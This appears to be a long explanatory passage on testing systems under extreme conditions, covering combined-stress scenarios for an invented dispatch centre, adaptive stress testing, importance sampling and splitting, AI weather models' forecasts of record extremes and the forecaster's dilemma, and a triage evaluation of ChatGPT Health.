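In *HorusEye*, Yara (2026) added artificial fog and smoke to 3,811 photographs and made a "thermal" version of each. AI models then had to draw a box around a person described in words. The score measures how well that box overlaps the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match.

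| Model | Clear | Fog | Smoke | "Thermal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.638 | 0.573 | 0.568 | 0.397 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.589 | 0.575 | 0.547 | 0.214 |

Much stronger models have since replaced both, so the scores matter less than the method. One serious weakness of the method is that the "thermal" images are only the original photographs in black and white. A real thermal camera records heat, so a warm person stands out from a cold wall whatever the colours. The study also tested only one strength of fog and smoke, so its results can't show whether performance falls gradually or suddenly as conditions worsen.

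Missing data need a separate test because software often fills the gaps. Pias and colleagues replaced a missing vital sign with the patient's last reading or, if there wasn't one, with a normal value. For some models, they also added a marker showing that the value had been filled in. This is common practice, but a model that ignores the marker could treat a patient with a disconnected monitor as healthy. Testers can check for this by deleting one sensor's readings at a time from the records of very sick patients. Similarly, ShakeAlert's replay set includes noisy data and calibration signals because a faulty or recalibrating sensor can produce signals that look like an earthquake.

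### Injected faults and live drills

Fault injection tests how a system copes when part of it fails, while the methods described so far test what a model does with its inputs. Testers deliberately break something around the model, for example by cutting a data link, filling a server's memory or delaying every message by five seconds. They write down beforehand what should happen and how quickly, then break one thing, measure the response and repair what they broke. Careful teams start on a copy of the system that handles no real calls.

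*Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (Janak, Dozier and colleagues, 2025) describes a test system that imitates the radio networks emergency crews use. Researchers can impair the connection and measure how well people and speech-recognition software understand what comes through. People generally did better than the software, and how speech was compressed for transmission greatly affected both. A dispatch centre therefore shouldn't assume that its software can understand speech over a poor connection just because its staff can.

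A live drill tests the staff as well as the software. Volunteers might phone the centre and describe scripted injuries while engineers cut a network connection and half the dispatchers move to the backup site. The drill can show whether anybody knows the backup password, whether the second site has the current map and whether people look at the model's flags when the room is noisy. The Copenhagen trial showed that good results on recordings reveal little about how staff will behave or whether the servers can handle the load.

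Drills are expensive, and staff who know they are in one don't fear for their own families as they might in a real disaster. Real callers still need help during a drill, so managers usually can't push the centre to the point of collapse. A drill with 300 scripted calls is also closer to one trial than to 300 because, as in a real earthquake, the calls all belong to the same event.

### One compound scenario for the dispatch centre

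Suppose the testers now test the invented centre with a simulated earthquake that combines four stresses: ten times the normal number of calls, poor audio, unfamiliar injuries and the loss of one of two data links. Neighbouring centres lend enough staff to answer every call, but all the calls go through the same servers.

On an ordinary day the centre has about three calls in progress at once. Its servers can analyse 40 at once, 20 through each data link. Poor audio doubles the computing that each call needs, because the speech-recognition software has to process unclear passages twice. Callers take longer to describe unfamiliar injuries, so calls last six minutes instead of four. The testers try each stress separately and then all of them together:

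| Test | Load, in ordinary calls at once | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 3 | 40 |
| Ten times the calls | 28 | 40 |
| Poor audio | 6 | 40 |
| Unfamiliar injuries | 4 | 40 |
| One data link down | 3 | 20 |
| All four | 83 | 20 |

The servers easily pass the test for each stress alone but fail when all four are combined, because three of the stresses multiply the load and the fourth halves the capacity. In the combined test, they can analyse only about 24% of the calls. If 100 callers in an hour are in mortal danger, and the model still recognises 60% of the emergencies it analyses, it flags about 14 of them, compared with 90 on an ordinary day.

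Combined stresses can also remove two sources of information that normally compensate for each other. A dispatcher can read the caller's location from the screen if the line is bad, or ask for the address if the data link is down. If both problems occur at once, the dispatcher may have no way to find the caller.

Such combinations are plausible. *TRIDENT* (2025) proposes a triage system for Caribbean emergency calls, based on the observation that stress, a shift into strong dialect and background noise all make speech recognition worse and often accompany real emergencies.

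In *Testing the ShakeAlert earthquake early warning system using synthesized earthquake sequences*, Böse, Andrews and colleagues (2023) added together recordings of two real earthquakes, shifting one by up to three minutes. Using 73 scenarios, they found that ShakeAlert could miss a large earthquake if a smaller one struck nearby just before it. One of its algorithms could not process two earthquakes at once. Testing only with single earthquakes would not reveal either weakness. Venezuela had two large earthquakes 39 seconds apart in June 2026, so such sequences are realistic test cases.

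Yara found that two changes to an image can reduce a model's accuracy when combined, even if neither does so alone. Gemini correctly identified whether a person was standing, sitting or lying in 94% of clear pictures. Cropping the pictures to show only the person raised this to 98%, and removing the colour left it at 94%, but doing both cut it to 68%. Without colour, the model apparently needed the background to work out which way up the person was.

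Combined tests can't replace separate ones, however. In the study by Pias and colleagues, logistic regression did far worse when several vital signs were critical, partly because it had learned to associate higher values of many signs with lower risk. The channel-wise model did far better, probably because several abnormal signs provided more evidence of danger. Testing only patients with several critical signs would have missed the channel-wise model's failure to detect a single dangerous one.

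### Choosing among endless scenarios

Ten stresses with three levels each give 59,049 combinations (3¹⁰). Computers can run many of these and search automatically for the worst, but doctors can't label them all, and a dispatch centre can hold perhaps two live drills a year.

Each cause in the hazard analysis should appear in at least one scenario. Causes with the same effect can often share a scenario; for example, a flood and a cyberattack may both cut the data link. Testers can then make sure that every pair of stresses occurs together in at least one scenario. For ten stresses at three levels, fewer than 20 well-chosen scenarios include every pair of settings. Testing pairs would have exposed the dispatch centre's problem, because its servers cannot handle ten times the calls when the audio is poor. Some failures occur only when three or more stresses combine, so testers should also add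 a few complete disasters, such as the reference earthquake.

The managers should also increase the severity in steps, because a single test at ten times the normal volume shows whether the centre copes at that level but not where it stops coping. With clear audio, familiar injuries and both links working, the centre's servers can handle about 14 times the normal number of calls. With the other three stresses, they run out of capacity at 2.4 times, which a bad winter storm might reach. The system could therefore fail every few years, though the managers may have been preparing for a once-a-century earthquake.

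Finally, testers should keep some scenarios secret from the developers. Even honest developers can end up fixing little beyond what a known test measures. Google's rerun of the 2023 Turkish earthquake had this weakness, and a public collection such as Extreme Weather Bench will come to share it as more developers train on its events. Known scenarios can still show whether an update has brought back an old fault, and Böse and colleagues recommend 25 of theirs for ShakeAlert's standard tests.

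A secret scenario loses much of its value once the developers learn why their system failed it, but they need some information to fix the fault. The testers could report the kind of failure, such as "misses emergencies on bad lines during a surge", and keep the calls private. Someone other than the testers should check the secret cases, since a mislabelled one could cause a good system to fail and the developers would be unable to object. A centre with 30 scenarios might publish 20 and keep 10 secret, using five to test the first release and five to test the next version.

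## Searching for failures in simulation

A dispatch centre that can hold only two live drills a year can run millions of simulated ones and use a program to search them for the worst cases. Engineers use such searches to find a failure, see how it happens and fix it, or to estimate how often failures would occur in real use. A program that steers a simulated truck towards collisions may crash it in 95% of runs, but that figure does not show how often the truck would crash on a road.

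### Adaptive stress testing

Random simulation seldom makes a good system fail. In adaptive stress testing, a program learns which kinds of bad luck do the most damage. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, set out the method, which works like this:

1. A simulator runs the system in artificial surroundings, one time step after another. The testers don't need to know how the system works inside.
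2. At each step, a search agent (a program that learns by trial and error) chooses the disturbances, meaning whatever the simulator would otherwise leave to chance, such as a gust of wind or a pilot's turn.
3. Each disturbance adds the logarithm of its probability to the agent's score, so an unlikely one costs more than a likely one.
4. If the run ends in a failure, the agent gets a bonus. If it doesn't, the agent gets a penalty that grows with the distance from failure, so that near misses guide the search.
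5. The agent repeats this thousands of times and shifts towards the choices that scored best.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities. Three disturbances with a one-in-ten chance each have a joint probability of one in 1,000, so together they score −3 in base-10 logarithms. A single one-in-a-million disturbance scores −6. If both cases lead to a crash, the search reports the first because it is more likely. Without this part of the score, the search would mostly find crashes that no system could prevent, such as those in which an oncoming car swerves into its path at the last moment.

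Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, the successor to the TCAS system that large airliners already carry. ACAS X tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the prototypes as compiled programs whose internal state nobody could read, so the search agent chose the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator. The same seeds always produce the same flight, so engineers could replay any failure exactly.

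A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The search found one in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random simulation found none in the same computing time. The 18% is not a collision rate, because the researchers started from positions that were likely to lead to a near-collision. (Airliners collide in mid-air about once in 650 million flight hours, according to Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*.)

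Most of the failures had several causes. In one, ACAS X told a pilot to climb, but the aircraft passed below the other one during the five seconds before the pilot reacted, so the climb brought the two back together. In some three-aircraft encounters, each pair of aircraft exchanged messages about which should climb and which should descend. All three received contradictory messages and then got the same instruction, which did nothing to separate them. The search found this fault unaided, though the ACAS X developers already knew of it.

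The researchers also ran two simulators side by side with the same seeds, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, and rewarded the agent when only one failed. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 flight paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS did. A dispatch centre could compare an update with the old version in the same way, since an update that is better on average may still fail on calls the old version handled.

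Researchers have since applied the method to commercial driving software. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a driverless truck's planning software as another vehicle cut in front of the truck. The disturbances were errors in that vehicle's perceived position.

| Method | Runs | Runs ending in a collision |
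|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 2,000 | 0 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based search | 300 | About 3% |

The 2,000 clean runs alone would only have ruled out a collision rate above about 0.15%, by the zero-failure bound. The third method keeps the 30% of error sequences that bring the vehicles closest together, trains a generative model on them, produces new sequences from the model and repeats. It found only nine collisions, but they were more varied and needed much less improbable errors. Adaptive stress testing tended to repeat one pattern, so its hundreds of collisions may amount to only a few distinct faults. Warner and colleagues checked the third method's nine collisions against the truck's maximum braking power and found that four were unavoidable and the planner could have prevented the other five.

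A search that finds no failures may have missed some. Katz and colleagues point out that only formal methods, which consider every possible outcome under stated assumptions, can guarantee that none exist. These methods are hard to apply to large systems.

### Following the gradient to a worse storm

A search can be much faster if the simulator is differentiable, meaning it can calculate how a small change to each input would alter the outcome. The tester can then use gradient ascent, as Pias and colleagues did to generate their examples of deteriorating patients. Many AI weather models are differentiable because their developers train them using the same kind of calculation.

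Hakim and Agrawal used one to turn Hurricane Fiona into a storm like Sandy. They started from the actual state of the atmosphere two days before the target time, ran the forecast and measured how far the predicted pressure where Sandy came ashore was from a very low target. They then worked backward to find changes in the starting temperatures, winds and pressures that would reduce the gap. They did this 1,000 times. The first 200 rounds moved the storm to the right place, and the rest made it stronger.

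A penalty on large changes kept the starting state close to the real one. The size of that penalty largely determined how extreme the storm became:

| Penalty on changing the starting state | Lowest pressure two days later |
|---|---|
| None | 896 hPa |
| Standard | 919 hPa |
| Five times the standard | 940 hPa, about the same as Sandy |
| Ten times the standard | 950 hPa |
| No changes allowed | 976 hPa, with the storm near Nova Scotia |

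Hakim and Agrawal say that the choice of penalty is arbitrary, so the 919 hPa storm is not a worst case in any objective sense. Some evidence suggests that the storm is physically possible. The cold air that strengthened it was close to the record for the time of year at nearby weather stations, and higher-resolution versions of the model produced nearly the same storm. The method also worked on four other hurricanes. But the search used a grid with points about 300 km apart, which is far too coarse to represent a hurricane's core.

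The method does not give the probability of such a storm. Hakim and Agrawal made 1,000 random changes of similar size to the starting temperatures, and none produced anything close to it. This suggests the storm is unlikely, but 1,000 tries are too few to distinguish a one-in-10,000 event from a one-in-a-billion one. A city could still use the storm to test its evacuation plan, but an insurer would need a different method to set a price.

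### Importance sampling

Suppose the severity of each simulated day at the invented dispatch centre follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The centre fails when severity exceeds 4. The probability of failure on any given day, p, is about 0.00003, or one day in 86 years.

Plain simulation draws days at random and counts the failures. With n runs and a failure probability of p per run, the relative error of the estimated probability is about 1/√(np). Reducing the error to 10% therefore takes about 100 failures, or about 3 million runs if p is about 1 in 30,000. For aircraft, Katz and colleagues note that a one-in-a-billion event requires billions of simulated encounters.

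Importance sampling draws the days from a different distribution, in which failures are common, and then corrects for having done so. If the testers draw from a normal distribution centred on 4, half of the days are failures. Each failure must then count for much less than one, because such days are far more common in the simulation than in reality. The right weight for a day of severity x is its real probability density divided by the density the testers used:

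w(x) = exp(−x²/2) / exp(−(x − 4)²/2) = exp(8 − 4x).

A failure on a day of severity 4 counts as 0.00034 of a failure, and one on a day of severity 5 counts as 0.000006. The testers add up the weights of all the failures and divide by the number of runs. On average this gives exactly p, because the weights correct for simulating severe days more often than they occur.

The number of runs needed depends on how much the weights vary. If days without a failure count as zero, the average squared weight is exp(16) times the probability that a standard normal value exceeds 8, or about 5.5p². Subtracting the squared average, p², leaves a variance of 4.5p² per run. The relative error after n runs is then √(4.5/n). It reaches 10% at about 450 runs, roughly 7,000 times fewer than plain simulation would take.

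That reduction in runs depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the centre also fails when severity drops below −4, because managers send most of the staff home on very quiet days. This doubles the true probability of failure. Samples centred on 4 will almost never include such a day, so 450 runs would still give an estimate near 0.00003, with an apparent error of only 10%. If the samples did include a day of severity −4, its weight would be about 26 billion, and the estimated probability would be in the millions.

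*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to the outputs of language models, calls this problem under-coverage. In this example, simply drawing half of the days around 4 and half around −4 gives the right answer, again with about 450 runs.

Engineers seldom know where to centre the samples. With the cross-entropy method, they run a batch, see which runs came closest to failing, move the sampling distribution towards those and repeat. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) warns that the estimates become less stable when a system can fail in several separate ways. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) adapts a mixture of distributions instead, and reports accurate results in numerical examples with failure probabilities between one in 100 and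 one in 100,000. If an emergency system has a way of failing that none of the early runs came near, later rounds would not move towards it.

### Splitting

Some events build up over time, as a heat wave does over weeks of weather, so testers can't simply draw them from a shifted bell curve. With splitting methods, testers start many simulations, stop the unpromising ones along the way and copy the promising ones. If a tenth of the runs reach a first stage, a tenth of their copies reach a second, and so on through four stages, the probability of the event is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. With a thousand runs per stage, about 100 would succeed at each stage, while 4,000 ordinary runs would probably not produce the event.

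The difficulty is deciding which runs are promising. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, used an AI weather model to do this. They started 400 slightly different simulations of July in PlaSim, a fairly simple physics-based climate model. In the later part of the month, they paused the simulations every five days and used the AI model to forecast how hot the first week of August would be in each one. They copied the simulations with hot forecasts, dropped many of the cool ones, and weighted the resulting simulations to correct for the selection, as in importance sampling.

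PlaSim needs so little computing that the researchers could check the results against 50,000 plain simulations. For week-long heat waves over France and the US Midwest, the 400 guided runs matched those simulations even for events expected once in tens of thousands of years. Four hundred plain runs were accurate only for events expected about once in 50 years or more often. For a once-in-10,000-years heat wave, the method generally needed less than a hundredth of the computing that plain simulation would, although by one measure it still needed about a tenth for France.

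An older method chose runs by how hot each simulation already was. Its estimates levelled off after about 100 years, which falsely suggested that heat waves could get no worse. The AI model alone, without PlaSim, gave wrong frequencies for heat waves that recur every few decades, even with 50,000 runs. It could rank the simulations well enough to guide the search, but the probabilities had to come from PlaSim's physics-based simulations.

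Lancelin and colleagues checked the method against PlaSim. They leave open how well PlaSim's rare heat waves match those of the actual climate, so the results may not be accurate for France.

### Generated worlds

All these methods need a simulator that can produce extreme conditions. Driving simulators used to depend on scenes that a company's own cars had recorded, and those cars rarely record extreme events such as tornadoes. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a generative model that produces new scenes, including a tornado, a raging fire, a flooded street with floating furniture and an elephant in the road. The model builds on Genie 3, which Google DeepMind trained on a very large collection of videos. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to simulate the output of its cars' cameras and lidar, which measures distance with lasers.

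Engineers can change what the robotaxi does in a scene to see whether a different manoeuvre would have been safe. They can rearrange the road, the traffic signals and the other road users, or describe a change in words, such as fog or nightfall. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what the robotaxi's sensors would have recorded.

Waymo calls the results "hyper-realistic" but gives no measurements of realism or coverage. The lidar output most needs checking. Most people can judge whether a generated elephant looks right on camera, but few know what lidar would record in a flooded street at night, and Waymo may have little real data to compare it with. A generated flood may be easier for a planner to handle than a real one, so a planner that succeeds in simulation may still fail in a real flood.

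The examples also show a single car responding to its surroundings. To reproduce the backlog of requests during San Francisco's blackout, Waymo would have to simulate the whole fleet and its remote assistants, which hardly requires photorealistic scenery.

### Scenarios written by language models

Language models can write scenarios as text for a conventional simulator to run. Hodge and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot that must visit numbered tiles around a circular room without hitting obstacles. One language model wrote layouts intended to be difficult, and a second criticised them. After each layout had run in the simulator, the program requested similar layouts if the robot had done badly and something new otherwise. The whole process ran on a laptop.

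The researchers compared 512 of these layouts with two sets of 512 random ones and ran each layout 50 times. The robot failed more often and hit more obstacles on the machine-written layouts. The written descriptions helped explain why. Two of the three worst layouts had a dense cluster of obstacles near the robot's starting point, which gave the developers something specific to fix.

Part of the advantage may have come from clutter. The language model's layouts usually had the maximum of ten obstacles and 20 tiles, while the random layouts had between one and 20 tiles and often fewer obstacles. A fairer comparison would have included random layouts with ten obstacles and 20 tiles. Some of the model's layouts had more than ten obstacles despite the instructions, so a few of the failures may have occurred in conditions the robot wasn't meant to handle.

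Coverage was also narrower, because the model tended to put obstacles in regular patterns along eight compass directions, while the random layouts filled the room more evenly. Hodge and colleagues recommend using both kinds of layout. They have no absolute measure of coverage, because nobody knows how many hazards a search has missed, and they haven't tested the layouts on a physical robot. For a dispatch centre, a language model could probably write a thousand plausible earthquake calls in an afternoon, but they might all describe the kind of earthquake most common in news reports.

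### What the simulator leaves out

A search can choose only among disturbances that the simulator's builders included. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the pilots of one followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with their TCAS advice. In the simulator that Lee and colleagues used, pilots always obey ACAS X after a delay of a few seconds, so their search could not have found a collision like the one over Überlingen. Similarly, a search of Google's earthquake alerts could have revealed that vibrating phones spoil the measurements only if somebody had programmed the simulated phones to vibrate.

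Simulators can also produce failures that would hardly ever happen. Lee and colleagues found near-collisions in which one aircraft suddenly climbed or dived at another. They think these encounters are even rarer in reality than in the simulator, because it left out the early traffic warnings that pilots receive. Engineers who fix every failure a search finds could make the real system worse, for instance by adding so many alerts that pilots start to ignore them.

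Every estimated probability also depends on the distribution that the testers assumed. In the importance-sampling example, if the standard deviation of severity were 1.2 instead of 1, the centre would fail 13 times as often. The 450 runs would not reveal this, because their weights came from the wrong curve. Warner and colleagues assumed a bell curve for the truck's sensor errors instead of measuring them, and treated it as the largest error that a safety specification would allow. This is reasonable for finding faults but does not give a crash rate.

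The assumed distribution can also change which failure a search reports as most likely. The dispatch centre's servers run out of capacity at about 14 times the normal number of calls, or at 2.4 times if there are also poor audio, unfamiliar injuries and a broken data link. Suppose the 14-fold surge happens in one hour in a million. The testers assume that the 2.4-fold surge happens in one hour in 1,000, poor audio and unfamiliar injuries in one in 100 each, and a broken link in one in 1,000. If these four problems were independent, they would coincide in one hour in 10 billion, and the search would report the 14-fold surge. But a severe storm can cause all four. If a storm strikes in one hour in 10,000 and causes all four one time in ten, they coincide in one hour in 100,000, which makes the combination ten times as likely as the 14-fold surge.

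Aircraft engineers have good data for such assumptions. Katz and colleagues describe models of aircraft encounters, which researchers built from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. The ACAS X team then flew 279 scripted encounters with real aircraft and used the results to correct the simulator. For new types of aircraft, there may be too little data, so modellers have to rely on expert judgement.

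A dispatch centre preparing for an earthquake is in a similar position. Its testers can measure how long the servers take to process a noisy call during a live drill, and put that figure into the simulator. For the chance that an earthquake cuts both data links, they have to rely on estimates from engineers who know the cables and the ground beneath them, and those estimates may differ by a factor of ten. The centre can still run the search twice, once with the lowest estimate and once with the highest, and start with the failures that rank near the top both times.

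## When a result on extreme cases can be trusted

Testing a system on real extreme events avoids relying on a simulator's assumptions, but the results can still mislead. Their reliability depends largely on which events the testers choose, what they count as the correct answer and how they score the system. In 2026 researchers disputed two prominent results on these grounds, one about AI weather models and the other about a health chatbot.

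### Record heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can forecast weather more extreme than any they trained on. They used ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which divides the land outside Antarctica into about 244,000 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, the lowest temperature and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017. Anything beyond those values in 2020 counted as a record.

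This produced 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These records are far from independent, because one heat wave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring cells.

The AI models were GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather, and the physics-based model was HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast. Over all of 2020, the AI models generally had smaller errors than HRES, except for Pangu-Weather's temperature forecasts. But HRES did better on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every forecast range, and its lead was largest at short range. The results for 2018 were similar.

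The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme the records were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather beat the old record, as if forecasts were softly capped near the most extreme value in the training data. The models also tended to miss the same events, so agreement among several of them is weak evidence that a forecast is right. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models have a systematic problem with extrapolation, and that weather services should keep running physics-based models alongside them.

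### The forecaster's dilemma

According to two replies from October 2026, even an excellent forecast can look bad if testers judge it only on events that turned out to be extreme. To illustrate with an invented example, suppose every outcome is the sum of a predictable part and unpredictable noise, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. A perfect forecaster knows the predictable part exactly but nothing about the noise, so the best single-number forecast is the predictable part.

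An outcome of 4 usually requires both the predictable and unpredictable parts to be large. The two parts are equally variable, so each contributes half on average. The perfect forecast therefore averages 2 when the outcome is 4, and 3 when it is 6. Someone who looks only at extreme outcomes will conclude that the forecaster underestimates them, and by more the more extreme they are, even though nobody could forecast the mean any better.

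A rival who simply doubles every forecast appears to do much better:

| | Perfect forecast of the mean | Doubled forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast when the outcome is 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Average squared error when the outcome is 4 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Average squared error over all cases | 1 | 2 |
| Forecasts of 4 or more in 100,000 cases | 3 | 2,275 |

Outcomes of 4 or more occur about 234 times in 100,000 cases. The rival forecasts them ten times as often as they occur, and about 15 in every 16 of those forecasts are false alarms. If the public judges forecasters only on the disasters that happened, their best strategy is to always predict disaster, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

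The perfect forecast of the mean is no use for warnings either, since it almost never reaches 4. People need a probability instead. When the predictable part is 3, for example, the outcome has a 16% chance of exceeding 4, and a forecaster can't know more than that.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, apply this reasoning to the earlier test. Models such as GraphCast minimise squared error in training, so they forecast the average of all the ways the weather might develop, while HRES simulates one of them. Wessel and colleagues therefore argue that comparing the two kinds of forecast is not like-for-like.

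That explains why the AI models forecast too few records, but it doesn't fully explain their larger errors. In the invented example, a third forecaster could imitate a single simulation by adding fresh random noise to the predictable part. It would predict outcomes of 4 or more exactly as often as they occur. But when the outcome is 4, its forecasts would still average 2, because the new noise is unrelated to the real noise. Their average squared error in that case would be 5.5, worse than the perfect forecaster's 4.5. HRES must therefore have had some other advantage on the records.

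Zhang and colleagues also knew about the dilemma and guarded against it by reporting errors over all cases and counting false alarms. In one check, they compared HRES with an operational version of GraphCast on cases in which both had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still did better, even though that version of GraphCast had trained on data from the test year.

### Which record of the weather counts as the truth

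Part of HRES's advantage came from the data it was scored against. There isn't a thermometer in every grid cell, so researchers compare forecasts with a reconstruction of the weather. Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of scoring the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against the operational analysis, which is the estimate of the atmosphere's state that HRES starts from.

In the other October reply, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, reran the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid and scored every model against both references. These are the typical errors of forecasts made two days ahead, on events that were records in ERA5:

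| | Scored against ERA5 | Scored against the operational analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Heat: HRES | 2.27°C | 0.87°C |
| Heat: the three AI models | 1.42–1.48°C | 1.40–1.49°C |
| Wind: HRES | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| Wind: the three AI models | 1.50–1.60 m/s | 1.43–1.53 m/s |

When each model is scored against its own reference, the AI models' errors on record heat are 60% to 70% larger than HRES's, but when the same forecasts of the same events are all scored against ERA5, HRES is easily the worst of the four.

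The two references, ERA5 and the operational analysis, often differ on whether a record happened. In the rerun, ERA5 contained 7,754 heat records and the operational analysis 4,102, but only 2,548 appeared in both. This probably explains why HRES's error was smaller on heat records (0.87°C) than over all weather (0.96°C). HRES is unlikely to be better at records than at ordinary days, but two-thirds of the ERA5 records were not records in the operational analysis, which was used to score it.

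The wind results depend less on the choice of reference. HRES had the smallest error on observed wind records with every reference Van Velthoven and colleagues used, although the AI models did better against ERA5 when both they and HRES had forecast a record.

### A score that counts false alarms

Proper scores address the forecaster's dilemma because a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting true probabilities. The simplest is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. When the chance of exceeding 4 is 16%, a forecaster who reports 16% will average 0.13, and one who reports 50% will always score 0.25. If testers kept only the cases in which the outcome exceeded 4, the honest forecaster would score 0.71, and the one who exaggerated the risk would look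 better with 0.25.

A Brier score covers one threshold, such as 40°C. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold z:

CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1{x ≤ z}]² dz.

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be z or lower, and the second term is 1 if the actual outcome x was z or lower and 0 otherwise. For extremes, testers use a threshold-weighted version that adds up only the part above a limit u, such as the old record:

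∫ᵤ^∞ [F(z) − 1{x ≤ z}]² dz.

Suppose the old record is 40°C. If the temperature reaches 43°C, a forecast loses points for each degree between 40°C and 43°C that it treated as unlikely. If the temperature reaches only 38°C, the forecast still loses points for any probability it placed above 40°C. Testers average the score over all days, so a model that constantly predicts records loses points on the many days without one. They also choose the limit from historical data before seeing the outcomes, so they can't pick one that happens to reward exaggerated forecasts.

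### What the October replies found

Both replies applied scores of this kind to ensembles, sets of forecasts that together represent the range of possible weather. They compared AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble of 50 forecasts, for 2022.

Wessel and colleagues tested only heat, using two Google DeepMind systems, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast. Three days ahead, their Brier scores for record heat were 24% and 21% better than the physics ensemble's. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than all 50 of the physics forecasts, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than every physics forecast made 36 hours earlier, while the AI ensembles still gave it a substantial probability. (The share of records missed is itself a one-sided measure, since an ensemble can reduce it by spreading its forecasts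 very widely. The Brier score penalises that.)

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind. At the level of the old record, all four had better threshold-weighted scores than the physics ensemble for temperature. Two days ahead, the improvement was 18% to 34% for heat and 34% to 41% for cold. Ten days ahead, it fell to 2% to 10% for heat and 9% to 17% for cold. For wind two days ahead, three of the models were 16% to 19% better than the physics ensemble, and the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse. At longer ranges, two of those three no longer beat the physics ensemble on winds far beyond the old record.

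The AI models' lead on heat grew to between 55% and 62% for temperatures that beat the old record by a wide margin (two standard deviations of the local yearly extremes). This result is among the weakest. Only 28 readings over land were that extreme, and some of them probably came from the same heat wave. Most of the improvement came from days when no such heat occurred, because the physics ensemble predicted it about eight times as often as it happened. On the 28 readings themselves, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse than the physics ensemble's. But scoring only those readings favours an ensemble that predicts extreme heat too often, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. Neither number is enough to tell how well WeatherNext 2 would forecast the next such heat wave.

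The choice of reference also affects the results, because an AI model tends to do best against the reference it was trained on. When Van Velthoven and colleagues scored every forecast against the operational analysis, the three AI ensembles that start from ERA5 generally fell behind the physics ensemble on heat just above the old record. Wessel and colleagues' two systems, which were trained on the operational analysis, lost most of their lead when scored against ERA5.

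Weather station data are a more neutral test because none of the AI models had trained on them directly. Wessel and colleagues used 5,778 stations and found that the two AI systems still beat the physics ensemble on record heat, by 10% and 7% three days ahead and by 19% and 16% three and a half days ahead, when it was daytime over most land. About half of the station records were hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics ensemble. A city that relied on the AI systems alone would still often have been surprised by record heat.

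This evidence reverses the earlier conclusion about record heat, but only for AI systems that produce probabilities. It covers one year, and ECMWF has since given its physics ensemble a finer grid. It also concerns local records. A temperature that London has never had may be ordinary in Seville, so a model can learn from data on other places. The replies therefore don't contradict the experiment in which a model trained without strong cyclones from anywhere failed to forecast one.

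AI systems now predict a cyclone's path better than its strength. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that the model behind WeatherNext 2 forecast the locations of about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 more accurately than the physics ensemble did. But it underestimated their peak winds for roughly the first half of the forecast period, while the physics ensemble's average error stayed below 10%. Hurricane Isaias showed the same pattern in October 2026. The AI model's winds looked more like those in ERA5, which is known to show cyclones as too weak, than like those in the operational data used for its later training.

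Chalumeau and colleagues tested models only on storms that actually formed. They acknowledge that a full test would include periods without a cyclone, because their results can't show how often a model predicts one that never forms.

### ChatGPT Health and the 52%

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, on 7 January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one with test results added, for a total of 60 cases. Three doctors assigned each case one of four levels. A meant the patient could safely stay at home, B meant an appointment in the coming weeks, C meant an appointment within 24 to 48 hours, and D meant going to the emergency department at once.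 Half the cases had one correct level, and the rest had two acceptable ones.

The researchers put each case to the chatbot in 16 variants, changing the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether something such as a lack of insurance made it hard to get care. This gave 960 responses. On the cases with a single correct level, the results were worst at the two ends of the scale:

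| Correct level | Responses | Correct | Error at the extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 128 | 35% | 65% too urgent |
| B: within weeks | 128 | 93% | |
| C: within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | |
| D: emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% not urgent enough |

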